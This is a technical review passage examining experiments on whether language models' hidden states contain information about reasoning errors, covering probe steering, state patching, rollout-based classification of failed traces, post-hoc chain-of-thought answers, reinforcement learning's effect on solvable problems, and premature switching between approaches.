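Yuan and colleagues tried to improve the answers of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH problems with the probe that had predicted errors so well. They first steered against the probe's direction. With ŵ as the probe's weights scaled to length 1, they changed each hidden state h to

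h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

| Steering strength α | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 3B | 53% | 56% | 55% | 55% | 56% | 47% |
| Accuracy, 7B | 60% | 60% | 61% | 62% | 60% | 64% |

Even with 200 problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about 3.5 percentage points, so the gains are too small to mean much. The formula is also an odd way to remove an error signal, because it multiplies the state's component along ŵ by 1 − α. The component disappears at α = 1 and changes sign above 1. If correct and incorrect attempts lie on opposite sides of zero, as they roughly do in the standardised states the probe was trained on, strong steering pushes incorrect attempts towards the correct side but also pushes correct attempts towards the incorrect side.

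A direction that completely controlled correctness would then swap right and wrong answers, lowering the 3B model's accuracy from 53% to 47%, which matches the result at α = 8. The match is almost certainly a coincidence, since the same swap would have lowered the 7B model's accuracy to 40%, but it rose to 64%. Even so, accuracy alone cannot distinguish a direction that does nothing from one that fixes about as many answers as it breaks.

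In the second test, the researchers sampled several attempts at each problem and kept the one with the lowest error score:

| Model and number of attempts | Random choice | Probe's choice | Majority vote | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 3 attempts | 59% | 58% | 63% | 73% |
| 3B, 8 attempts | 60% | 63% | 67% | 84% |
| 3B, 12 attempts | 56% | 62% | 75% | 88% |
| 7B, 3 attempts | 71% | 71% | 71% | 84% |
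| 7B, 8 attempts | 70% | 73% | 76% | 91% |
| 7B, 12 attempts | 72% | 70% | 75% | 91% |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can fail to choose the correct attempt at a problem if it mostly detects difficulty, because it then gives all attempts at that problem nearly the same score. The real probe can probably distinguish between attempts to some degree. On the 3B model, it beat random choice by 3 points with 8 attempts and by 6 points with 12, which fits the weak signal it showed within problems. Majority voting, which counts only the final answers, still did better.

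In the third test, the researchers prompted each model to revise its solutions. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points, to 57% for the 3B model and 67% for the 7B model. When the researchers used the answer key to limit revision to wrong answers, accuracy rose by only 1 point, to 61% and 71%. The revisions fixed about one in 40 of the 3B model's wrong answers and one in 30 of the 7B model's. If the revisions were the same in both conditions, revising every answer also changed about 4% of all answers from right to wrong.

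Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that the model repeats the flawed computation behind the original error. But the same models often succeed when they start again. With three new attempts, the 3B model got at least one right answer on 73% of problems, compared with about 60% for a single attempt. Random sampling accounts for some of that difference, but the old solution in the prompt also seems likely to make the model repeat its mistake.

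### The patching test

For the fourth test, the researchers took problems on which a model had produced both right and wrong traces. They saved hidden states from a right trace and mixed them into another run,

h′ = (1 − α)h_wrong + αh_correct

or replaced the states completely. They also tried subtracting the error direction on the same problems.

| Intervention | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|
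| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with state from a correct trace | 35% | 33% |
| Mix, α = 0.3 | 52% | 20% |
| Mix, α = 0.5 | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the patches destroy the output and that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Their table supports this less clearly than their abstract suggests. Completely replacing the original states left the 7B model's accuracy unchanged, and in both models it did less damage than mixing the original and replacement states equally. If states from a correct trace were incompatible with the new run, complete replacement should have done the most damage. The average of two states may be unlike anything the model normally computes, even when either state alone would be usable.

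The 7B model's rise from 33% to 47% also conflicts with the headline finding, but it is too small to overturn it. All the 7B accuracies fit multiples of 1/15, and all the 3B accuracies fit multiples of 1/23, so the tests probably used 15 and 23 runs. The 7B rise would then be from 5 correct answers to 7. The 3B model's fall from 15 correct answers to 0 is much too large to be chance. However, its unpatched accuracy was 65%, so most of these runs would have succeeded without patching, and the test measures whether patching breaks good runs as much as whether it repairs bad ones.

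The four tests show only that none of these methods reliably improved accuracy. An error signal could still affect a model in ways that accuracy doesn't measure, such as making it hedge or check its work more often. If the signal mostly reflects how hard a problem is, the failure is unsurprising, because removing the signal doesn't make the problem easier.

### A small model with an exact label

It is often unclear where a real chain of thought goes wrong. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) built a task called ChainSearch in which a program can identify the exact point. The task is based on the Countdown numbers game, where the player combines up to six numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, a player can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. A move leads to a dead end if the remaining numbers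 can no longer produce the target. The paper's example of a dead end, 6 × 75 = 450, is wrong, because 3 × (50 ÷ 10) + 10 makes 25, and 450 − 25 is 425. This may be a slip in the text, but it leaves some doubt about how accurately the program labelled such moves.

The researchers trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch to write out its search, including a BACK token whenever it returned to an earlier set of numbers. After every move, they could label whether the target was still reachable without going back. The model solved 71% of the test puzzles, leaving 29% as failures to study.

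Linear probes could decode reachability and predict whether the final answer would be correct. The AUROC for predicting correctness was above chance early in the trace and reached about 0.94 by the end. By then, the written search largely shows whether the model has reached the target, so the late figure is less impressive than it looks. The early signal may partly reflect which puzzles are easy, as in the studies of larger models.

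Nwadike and colleagues steered hidden states using probe weights, the difference between the average states of successful and failed traces, and vectors trained to make a correct final answer more likely. In the main tests on attention heads, they compared answers to 256 puzzles with and without steering, and no setting corrected more than 5. In one setting, the difference of averages corrected 5 answers and spoiled 4. A trained vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3, and probe weights applied to all attention heads corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Steering other parts of the model, reversing the direction, or steering more often didn't produce a consistent gain either.

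Counting corrections and losses separately avoids the ambiguity in Yuan and colleagues' steering results and shows that steering changed very few answers in the main tests here. For the best of the three results above, a net gain of 2, the 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to +2.9 percentage points, which excludes a large improvement but not a small one. Steering also changed how long the traces were and how often the model backtracked, so the vectors had effects, but not consistently useful ones.

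The trained vectors are the strongest part of this evidence because they don't depend on a probe finding the right direction. However, the researchers optimised them to make the model write a correct final expression after a search that was already written out, and then tested them on new searches. The vectors may therefore help the model report a solution without helping it find one.

More basically, any single correctness direction is likely to fail because the right next move depends on the puzzle, and a vector that is the same for every puzzle cannot specify which two numbers to combine. At most, it can change general behavior, such as how often the model backtracks. Mehrafarin and Konstas found a similar contrast in larger models, where replacing the question-specific directions with one average direction per task removed the entire gain in mean accuracy across 25 tasks.

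### Separating validity from plausibility

A single vector can improve accuracy when many errors share one cause. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) studied syllogisms such as "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats". This argument is valid because its conclusion, though false, follows from the premises. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without a chain of thought, it correctly judged every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of valid arguments with a false conclusion.

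The researchers computed a validity direction, the difference between the model's average hidden states when it called arguments valid and when it called them invalid. They computed a truth direction the same way, using single statements that the model called true or false. The two directions had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, and steering with the truth direction in late layers could flip the model's judgements of validity. Directions for two unrelated judgements were much less similar to the validity direction.

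To separate the two concepts, they subtracted the average state during the truth task from the average during the validity task and added 1.5 times the result while the model judged validity. They measured bias as the model's accuracy when truth and validity point to the same answer, minus its accuracy when they conflict:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
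| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.6% | 82.2% | 0.348 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.5% | 96.7% | 0.213 | 0.043 |

The vector made Qwen2.5-32B less biased but hardly better at logic. If accuracy is again the average over the four groups of syllogisms, these figures imply that it rose from 64% to 79% on the conflicting cases and fell from 99% to 86% on the others.

The result for Qwen3-14B is much better evidence that a model can fail to use information it holds. The vector is the same for every syllogism, so it cannot supply the individual answers, and the model replies with one word, so it cannot write out a new solution. Before steering, most of this model's errors were valid arguments that it rejected because the conclusion was false. The vector may have just pushed the model towards "valid", but that would have worked only if the model's hidden states already distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones.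 Otherwise, the model would have accepted many invalid arguments too.

However, the researchers chose the layer and the factor of 1.5 by comparing results, which tends to inflate the gain. The steered accuracy of 96.70% also appears in their main table as the accuracy of the same model with a chain of thought. An appendix gives 98.47% for that condition, so a copying error is possible. A chain of thought alone reduced this model's bias to 0.014, so the result explains errors in direct answers, most of which disappear when the model reasons in writing.

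### Answers that exist before the chain

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to predict a model's eventual answer, right or wrong, from its hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. They used five Gemma and Qwen models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, sports, social norms and simple logical deduction. Their probe was the difference between the average hidden state when the model went on to answer "yes" and the average when it went on to answer "no".

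The AUROC was at least 0.988 on anachronisms and social norms, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. A chain of thought also generally helped most on the logical deduction questions, so the models probably worked out more of those answers while writing.

The researchers then steered along this direction at every token the model wrote, always away from an answer that had been correct. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a conference abstract of the same work, reports that this flipped the answer in over 50% of cases. That figure means little on its own, because a model reduced to guessing would also flip half of its answers on yes-or-no questions. A more informative comparison is with vectors of the same length at right angles to the probe's direction. The probe's direction flipped more answers than these did on every task, and the gap was widest in the two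 largest models, which the other vectors affected less.

In some steered chains, the model supported the new answer with invented facts, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it stated the facts correctly but drew the opposite conclusion. For example, it wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest. Cox and colleagues take both patterns as evidence that the direction represents an answer the model has already chosen, and that the vector doesn't just damage its reasoning.

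However, the steering often damaged the reasoning. In a sample of 200 flipped answers, a language model used as a judge found only false premises in 47, only a conclusion that didn't follow in 40, and both in 108. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". Stopping the steering just before the final answer would show how much of the effect comes through the reasoning.

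### A chain that supports an early mistake

These results suggest a competing explanation for wrong chains of thought. The model may settle on a wrong answer before it writes anything and then produce reasoning that supports it. In that case, the early hidden states contain the wrong answer, rather than a right one that the model later loses while reasoning.

Cox and colleagues steered models from right answers to wrong ones. This shows that steering can produce chains that end in wrong answers, but not that ordinary errors arise in the same way. Their probe scores are more direct evidence about ordinary errors. On anachronisms, Qwen2.5-7B answered 87% of questions correctly using chain-of-thought, and the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 1.000. That score includes the 13% of answers that were wrong, so in nearly all of those cases the hidden state already indicated the wrong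 answer before the chain began.

An early answer isn't necessarily final, though. This model's answers on anachronisms were almost perfectly decodable in advance, but it still usually followed misleading text. When the researchers replaced 50 of its correct chains on these questions with an ellipsis, only 6% of its answers changed. When they substituted a similar chain with a mistake in it, 78% changed.

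Early commitment also can't explain most errors in multi-step arithmetic. Llama answers only about 9% of GSM8K problems correctly without a chain of thought, so it can't have the right answer in advance for most of the problems it eventually solves. If it commits to a wrong answer first on those problems, it must later abandon it. In the puzzles of Kudo and colleagues, the final result usually became decodable only near the end of the chain. Early commitment is more plausible on yes-or-no questions where the model strongly favors one answer before reasoning.

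The early answer may also matter less in models trained to reason at length. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the early answer was clearly decodable only on anachronism questions, and steering changed answers only slightly more often than arbitrary vectors did.

### Why transplants succeed and patches fail

Differences between the two experiments could explain why Yuan and colleagues' patches failed while, in the GSM8K transplants, at least one hidden state led to the right answer on nearly every problem. The results seem contradictory, but both may be consistent with the same account of what the hidden states contain.

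Mehrafarin and colleagues inserted a state once, before the model had written anything, so the patched run began with only the question. Yuan and colleagues describe their target both as a wrong trace and as a new generation. A patch made during a run leaves the existing text in place, and later tokens can still attend to it, so any mistake in that text works against the patch. The failed revisions and the misleading chains in the anachronism test show that written reasoning can strongly influence what follows.

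Changing the state repeatedly can also ruin a run, even when the direction is good. When Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated the state once towards the average of a question's successful states, Llama's accuracy across 25 tasks was 80%, but it was only 6% when they applied the same rotation at every token. The repeated rotation also lengthened the outputs from 17 tokens to 111 on average, close to the limit of 128. The collapse that Yuan and colleagues saw in the 3B model therefore doesn't show that states from correct traces lack useful information, because mixing two states during a run may prevent the model from continuing normally.

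The two studies differ even more in their scoring. Mehrafarin and colleagues counted a question as recovered if any of thousands of patches worked, whereas Yuan and colleagues reported average accuracy. Every problem in Yuan and colleagues' patching test already had at least one correct trace, so recovery by Mehrafarin and colleagues' standard would have been 100% without any patch.

Using the same relative position and layer for every question gives a fairer figure for the transplant study. With a generous length limit, the best such location, in the first quarter of the chain, led to the right answer on 80% of questions, including some whose original chain was correct. Llama reaches 84.6% with an ordinary chain of thought. No location later in the chain exceeded 24%. These results would be expected if the early states mainly start a new solution.

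When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the hidden states used in successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of those patches still produced the right answer, so some successes don't require a state from the chain. The rest depended on something in the real states, but that could equally be information about the problem or a tendency to begin an explanation.

Researchers could test the role of the written text by taking hidden states from correct traces and inserting each one once into a direct-answer prompt, once into a wrong trace just before its first mistake, and once into the same trace just after it. If the insertions worked in the first two cases but not the third, the written mistake would be the main obstacle. If they worked only in the direct-answer prompt, the benefit would probably come from starting again.

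## What repeated attempts at the same problem show

Researchers can also test a model's ability by having it try the same problem again, which doesn't require changing its hidden states. The model can start from the question alone or continue from a failed trace that researchers have cut short. A prefix is the trace up to the cut, and a rollout is one continuation sampled from it. If many rollouts from a prefix reach the right answer, the model could still have solved the problem at that point. If none do, either the problem is too hard for the model or the text so far keeps the model from solving it, and rollouts from earlier prefixes help researchers tell which.

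### Three types of wrong trace

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* applied this method to traces from its two Qwen3 models (4B and 8B). The researchers had sampled four traces from each model on nearly all of 35,854 hard math problems. Of these traces, 28,699 were wrong for the 4B model (20%) and 24,871 for the 8B model (17%). The researchers split each wrong trace into steps of at least 400 tokens, then ran 8 rollouts (16 for some prefixes) from the bare question, from the ends of the first two steps, and from the end of every second step after that.

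The continuation value V(t) is the probability that a rollout from the end of step t gives the right answer, with t = 0 for the bare question. The researchers estimate it by the share of rollouts that succeed. The best reachable value is the highest continuation value at that step or any later one in the same trace:

V*(t) = the maximum of V(t′) over all t′ ≥ t

As t grows, the maximum covers fewer prefixes, so V* never rises. A trace counts as unrecoverable from the first step at which V* is 0.1 or less. One success in 16 rollouts (0.0625) is therefore not enough to make a prefix recoverable, but one in 8 (0.125) is.

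| Type of wrong trace | Best reachable value | Share, 4B | Share, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 0.1 or less from the start | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| Lost partway | Above 0.1 at first, then 0.1 or less | 39.2% | 38.2% |
| Near miss | Above 0.1 to the end | 5.2% | 8.6% |

Capability gaps are the most frequent type in both models, and fewer than half of the wrong traces were ever recoverable. The researchers' example of a trace lost partway is an attempt that sets up a valid approach, makes a sign error and then continues down the wrong branch. The median trace of this type became unrecoverable 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. In most cases the best reachable value was already low just before that step, so many of these attempts seem to have gotten worse gradually rather than failed at a single mistake.

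### How much a capability gap proves

The researchers caution that a capability gap means only that no sampled continuation (in practice, at most one in 16) reached a correct answer. One reason for caution is that the rollouts stopped at 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could run to about 16,000. If a problem takes the model 8,000 tokens to solve, it could fail in every rollout from the bare question.

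Eight attempts are also few. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, calculated how often a small sample misses an ability that a large one would reveal. If k attempts include at least one success with probability q, then n attempts all fail with probability

P(no success in n) = (1 − q)^(n/k)

If a model solves a problem on 1.8% of attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but only a 13% chance in eight.

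Noise can also push a trace in the other direction, because V* is the highest of many rough estimates. If the true value is 0.05 at ten prefixes, the trace should count as a capability gap. But with eight rollouts from each prefix, the chance that all 80 fail is 0.95^80, or about 2%, and a single success puts a prefix above the threshold. The extra rollouts correct some of these cases. A smaller set of labels for the 4B model, based on only 4 or 8 rollouts per prefix, suggests that such errors occur in practice. Of the 815 traces labelled as lost partway in that set, 76 were labelled as capability gaps and 8 as near misses in the larger collection.

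Problems answered with yes, no or a letter account for 47% of the 4B model's wrong traces. A model that guessed on a yes-or-no question would fail eight times in a row only 0.4% of the time, so a capability gap on such a question means that the model keeps arriving at the same wrong answer. It may lack the means to reach the right one, but it could also be misreading the question the same way each time, or committing early to an answer as in the experiments of Cox and colleagues. A successful rollout on these questions is also weaker evidence of ability because it could be a lucky guess.

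### Reading the type of failure from hidden states

The researchers' confidence probe estimates the chance that a trace is right. They checked which wrong traces it missed, counting one as missed if the probe put that chance at 50% or higher at the last step.

| Type of wrong trace | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Lost partway | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

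The high rates are partly due to the cutoff. Since 83% of the 8B model's traces were correct, a well-calibrated probe will seldom give a probability below 50%. But the cutoff doesn't explain why the probe missed traces lost partway so much more often than near misses. After the researchers controlled for trace length, answer position, difficulty and the best reachable value at the start, the gap was still 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model. It was 3.7 points for the 4B model, below the 8-point minimum they had set beforehand. A possible reason for the gap is that a model firmly settled on a wrong answer writes and computes much as it does when settled on a right one.

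A second probe on the same hidden states reversed the order. For wrong traces, it learned to predict the share of successful rollouts at each prefix instead of the final result. With the 8B model, the confidence probe scored a trace lost partway above a near miss 76% of the time, and the second probe did so 40% of the time. The two probes also differed in other details of their training. The reversal is unsurprising, because near misses by definition have more successful rollouts at the end, but it shows that a probe's ranking of failures depends on its training target. One therefore cannot read the ranking as the model's own estimate of how badly an attempt has gone.

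The hidden states only weakly indicate whether the model could have solved a problem it got wrong. A classifier that read one finished wrong trace per problem separated capability gaps from traces that went wrong partway with an AUROC of 0.721 for the 8B model. It used features from transcoders, which are networks that imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons with many rarely active units. The best baseline without access to the model's internal activity scored 0.666. The classifier scored 0.646 when it used the hidden states directly instead of transcoder features.

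The probes were generally no better at finding the step at which a trace became unrecoverable than a length rule, which always picks a step at the same fraction of the trace. On 2,289 traces from the 4B model, the rule came within two steps of the correct one 46.9% of the time. A probe trained for this purpose averaged 46.3%, and none of its ten training runs beat the rule. For the 8B model, the only probe tested reached 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule. An average of five 4B probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training schemes, so the states may contain a little more information about this step than trace length does.

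These failures are poor evidence that the information is absent. Because of an extraction error, the hidden state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step in about half of the traces. The labels are also based on few rollouts.

### More tokens or a fresh start

The length limit on rollouts also makes them harder to interpret. If rollouts of 1,024 tokens fail from an early prefix but succeed from a later one, the model may have produced something useful in between, or the remaining work may have become short enough to fit within the limit. Bulut examined this problem with Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B on 89 MATH problems of intermediate difficulty (178 problem-model pairs).

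To separate the two, Bulut compared each prefix with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. If p(t; B) is the success rate from a prefix of t tokens with B more to write, and R(C) the success rate from scratch with C tokens, the advantage of the prefix is

adv(t) = p(t; B) − R(t + B)

A 3,072-token prefix continued for 1,024 more tokens is compared with a fresh attempt of 4,096 tokens. Only one of the 178 combinations involved a problem that fresh attempts of that length did not solve and a prefix that brought the success rate to 75%, with an advantage of at least 50 points. Almost all the other apparent breakthroughs came from the token limit.

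The fresh attempts also showed how misleading a short limit can be. On the later and larger group of problems, leaving out those that a model could solve almost at once, the share solved from scratch was:

| Token limit | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 3B | 0% | 19% | 45% | 79% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 10–12% | 10–12% | 10–12% | 10–12% |

With a limit of 1,024 tokens, Ministral seemed unable to solve any of these problems, but it solved most of them when the limit was higher. This suggests that some of Qwen3's capability gaps would also disappear with a limit above 4,096 tokens, although the models and problems differ too much to estimate how many.

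Bulut describes Gemma as limited by capability within this range. But a higher token limit cannot help a model that stops well before reaching it. In the held-out test data, only 13 of 34 full-length runs went beyond 2,048 tokens, though Bulut doesn't break this down by model. Gemma also sometimes seemed to do worse with a higher limit. On 18 of its 40 problems, the success rate fell at least once as the limit rose, and on five it fell by at least half. With only four attempts at each limit, some of these drops must be due to chance.

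Bulut tested how much a long prefix from Ministral helped on 13 problems. Continuing the prefix beat a fresh attempt in all nine cases with an exact comparison, by a median of 31 points. The selection favoured the prefix, because Bulut chose problems on which continuations from the last prefix had succeeded at least six times in eight. Even so, fresh attempts with 8,192 tokens reached a 75% success rate on 11 of the 13 problems. The model's earlier work mostly saved tokens and rarely led to answers it could not have reached by starting again.

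Many prefixes also led to neither consistent success nor consistent failure. Bulut took 148 prefixes from which one to three of four rollouts had succeeded and ran four more rollouts from each. After eight rollouts, 55 of these prefixes still had three to five successes. For those 55, success depended heavily on which tokens the model happened to sample, so a wrong answer is weak evidence about what the prefix contained.

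### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

The same question arises about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which greatly improves reasoning models. A model makes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If this only raises the probability of solutions the model could already produce, many of the original model's errors were failures to use an existing ability, but if it creates new solutions, the original model lacked something.

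Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the first view. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B on a set of difficult math problems, training more than doubled accuracy on a single attempt but slightly reduced the number of problems within reach:

| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
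|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The original model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the original had not solved. Training on a stronger model's written solutions instead raised the success rate at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but adds no fundamentally new reasoning.

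With many samples, however, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. Of 25 grade-school problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one sound solution, as did five of the six hard AIME problems that they could judge. Their standard may have been generous, because one of the two solutions they print as correct contains two arithmetic errors. In a problem about the 900 residents of Aimeville, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then writes 805 where it should have 905. The errors cancel out and give the correct answer, 73.

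In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) addressed this weakness by counting a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both the right answer and correct reasoning, as judged by another language model. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its original version at every number of attempts up to 1,024. This seriously challenges the claim that the original model can already solve everything the trained model can, though the result depends on whether the judge, itself a reasoning model, graded the original model's less orderly solutions fairly.

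Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Let c be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, and let such attempts reach the right answer with probability α and the others with a lower probability β. The training method scores each attempt by how far its reward exceeds the group's average, divided by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. The average score of an attempt with correct reasoning is

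(1 − c)(α − β) / σ

This is positive, so training favours correct reasoning. But the argument requires that some attempts already contain correct reasoning. If every attempt fails, all rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The result therefore fits the view that training amplifies what the model can already do.

Chen and colleagues argue instead that training adds some solutions and loses others. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a set of math problems and tracked 976 problems from three other benchmarks. The original model had failed 265 of these in all 256 attempts at each problem. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of the 265 (26%) at least once. After 20 passes, it solved 38 of them (14%) but no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the original model could solve, so it solved fewer problems overall than the original.

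However, 43 of the 70 problems newly solved after two passes were solved only once in 256 attempts. If a model's ability hasn't changed and only one of 512 attempts succeeds, that success is as likely to fall in the second half as in the first. Only three of the 70 problems were solved five or more times. Five successes would all fall in the second half by chance about 3% of the time.

A better control would be another 256 attempts by the untrained model. Chen and colleagues don't report one, but their main results allow a rough estimate. When the original model's attempts increased from 128 to 256, it solved about 38 more problems across the three benchmarks. If another doubling added as many, the untrained model would also have solved about 14% of the 265, the same share as the model solved after the full training. The 26% solved after two passes is well above this, so some of the early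 gain is probably real. The evidence for the losses is stronger, since the model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times before training.

Chen and colleagues also trained the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed. The training data contained no correct attempts, so training could only make the wrong ones less likely. On two difficult benchmarks, the trained model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the original model did. The extra correct answers cannot have come from the training attempts, so the model must have been able to generate them once its usual mistakes became rarer.

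Newer results are mixed. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 stages of training on GSM8K. Accuracy on the first try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Probes detected planted reasoning mistakes about equally well throughout, with AUROCs between 0.798 and 0.840, so the training apparently did little to improve the model's internal detection of errors. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the share of problems that Qwen3-14B solved within 64 tries fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Both figures would fit a test of 30 problems, in which case the difference is one problem.

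Differences in what models were trained on before reinforcement learning may explain part of the disagreement. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mainly made existing solutions more likely when the model had already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions. In a model without that training, it also increased success within 32 attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training should treat preserving rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones as separate tasks.

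Reinforcement learning in these experiments mostly raised the probability of answers that the original model could already reach, though there is some evidence that it also added answers the original model could not reach. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results could differ for larger models with much longer training. Failing every attempt is still evidence that a model lacks an ability, and this evidence gets stronger with more attempts and more tokens. It is never proof, because even 1,000 attempts can miss a factual answer that a probe ranks first.

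### What a successful retry shows about the failed run

As with the transplants, a correct new attempt shows that the model can reach the answer, but not that the failed run contained it. In the Qwen3 data, 71% of the 4B model's traces lost partway, and 72% of the 8B model's, came from problems on which at least one of the other original traces was correct. Unless the correct trace was a lucky guess, the model had what it needed to solve these problems, but it may have worked out the answer only in the successful trace.

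Rollouts from the failed trace are more informative, because they can draw on everything the model had computed up to that point. If the model held the right answer near the end and merely failed to state it, late rollouts should recover it fairly often. In traces that became unrecoverable partway through, they almost never did, even on problems the model could often solve. In 37% of the 8B model's traces of this type, at least one earlier prefix had led to the right answer in more than half of its rollouts. After the trace became unrecoverable, no prefix led to the right answer in more than one of 16 rollouts.

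The answer could still have been present in a form the model did not use, as may have happened with Gemma's wrong sums. But for traces lost partway, the rollouts give no sign that the model held the answer. A written mistake that leads every later continuation to a wrong answer would explain the rollouts equally well.

In near misses, the model is more likely to have already held the correct answer, because it could still reach that answer from the last recorded prefix, but near misses make up only 5% to 9% of the wrong traces. Even in a near miss, a rollout may include up to 4,096 tokens of new reasoning, enough to solve many problems from scratch. Researchers could repeat the rollouts from the last prefix with room for only the final answer. If the correct answer still appeared often, and more often than when the model answered the question with no prior reasoning, the failed trace must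 have brought the model close to the correct answer.

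## Correct steps that are written down and then lost

Some wrong traces contain a correct result in plain text, so a reader can find it without a probe or a rollout. In the plane problem from the transplant study, for example, the chain reached the correct result of 5 hours, but its final answer was 2.

A model can write down a correct result and then lose it, either because it fails to identify the result as correct or because it abandons the result to try something else. Both are failures to use information the model already holds, since the trace contains the answer but the output doesn't reflect it. A model can also have the right method and make an error carrying it out. It may then never have produced the correct result, so the error isn't necessarily a failure to use information, even though the model had the means to avoid it.

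### Correct thoughts in wrong answers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, argued that reasoning models often find a promising approach and drop it too early, which they call underthinking. They examined wrong answers, mainly from QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, to hard math and science questions. They collected phrases that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively", and used Llama 3.3 70B to find these phrases in each response and identify which ones marked a real change. They counted the text between two changes as one thought.

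Two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each thought. Each received the problem, the thought and the correct answer, and rated its confidence that the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if either model gave it the top rating. By this standard, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought.

A correct thought in this sense can be far from a correct answer. In the paper's main example, QwQ took 411 tokens to recognise that two equations resemble those of ellipses. It then changed approach, wrote 7,270 more tokens and guessed. Recognising the ellipses was a good start but left nearly all the algebra undone. The judges were also models other than QwQ, and they had the correct answer. Even a careful restatement of the problem might earn the top rating, because a strong solver can get from there to the solution. Sampling QwQ's own continuations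 from the end of the thought would be a better test.

Judging errors are a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues checked the judges on the final thoughts of 90 responses, and the judges accepted 18% of the 55 wrong ones. If the judges made this error independently on each thought, they would accept at least one of six wrong thoughts 70% of the time, and at least one of ten 87% of the time. QwQ's responses on AIME 2024 contain about 16 switching words on average, so judging errors alone could produce a figure like the reported 70%. Errors within one response are probably correlated, which would lower the calculated percentages, but the reported figure is still weak evidence that most wrong responses contained a usable start.

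The researchers also tested whether staying with an approach helps. During the first 600 tokens of each thought, they subtracted 3 from the model's score for each switching word, which cuts the odds of choosing that word to about a twentieth of their original value.

| Model and test | Switching words per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| QwQ, GPQA | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6% → 59.1% |
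| QwQ, hardest MATH problems | 12.6 → 5.7 | 83.1% → 83.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |

Accuracy rose every time, but the largest gain came with the smallest cut in switching. DeepSeek-R1 used less than half as many switching words, but its error rate only fell from 26% to 25%. If early switching caused most of its errors, the penalty should have removed more of them. The test is crude, though, because the penalty also makes a model less likely to abandon an approach that has failed.

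### Checking whether a branch can still succeed

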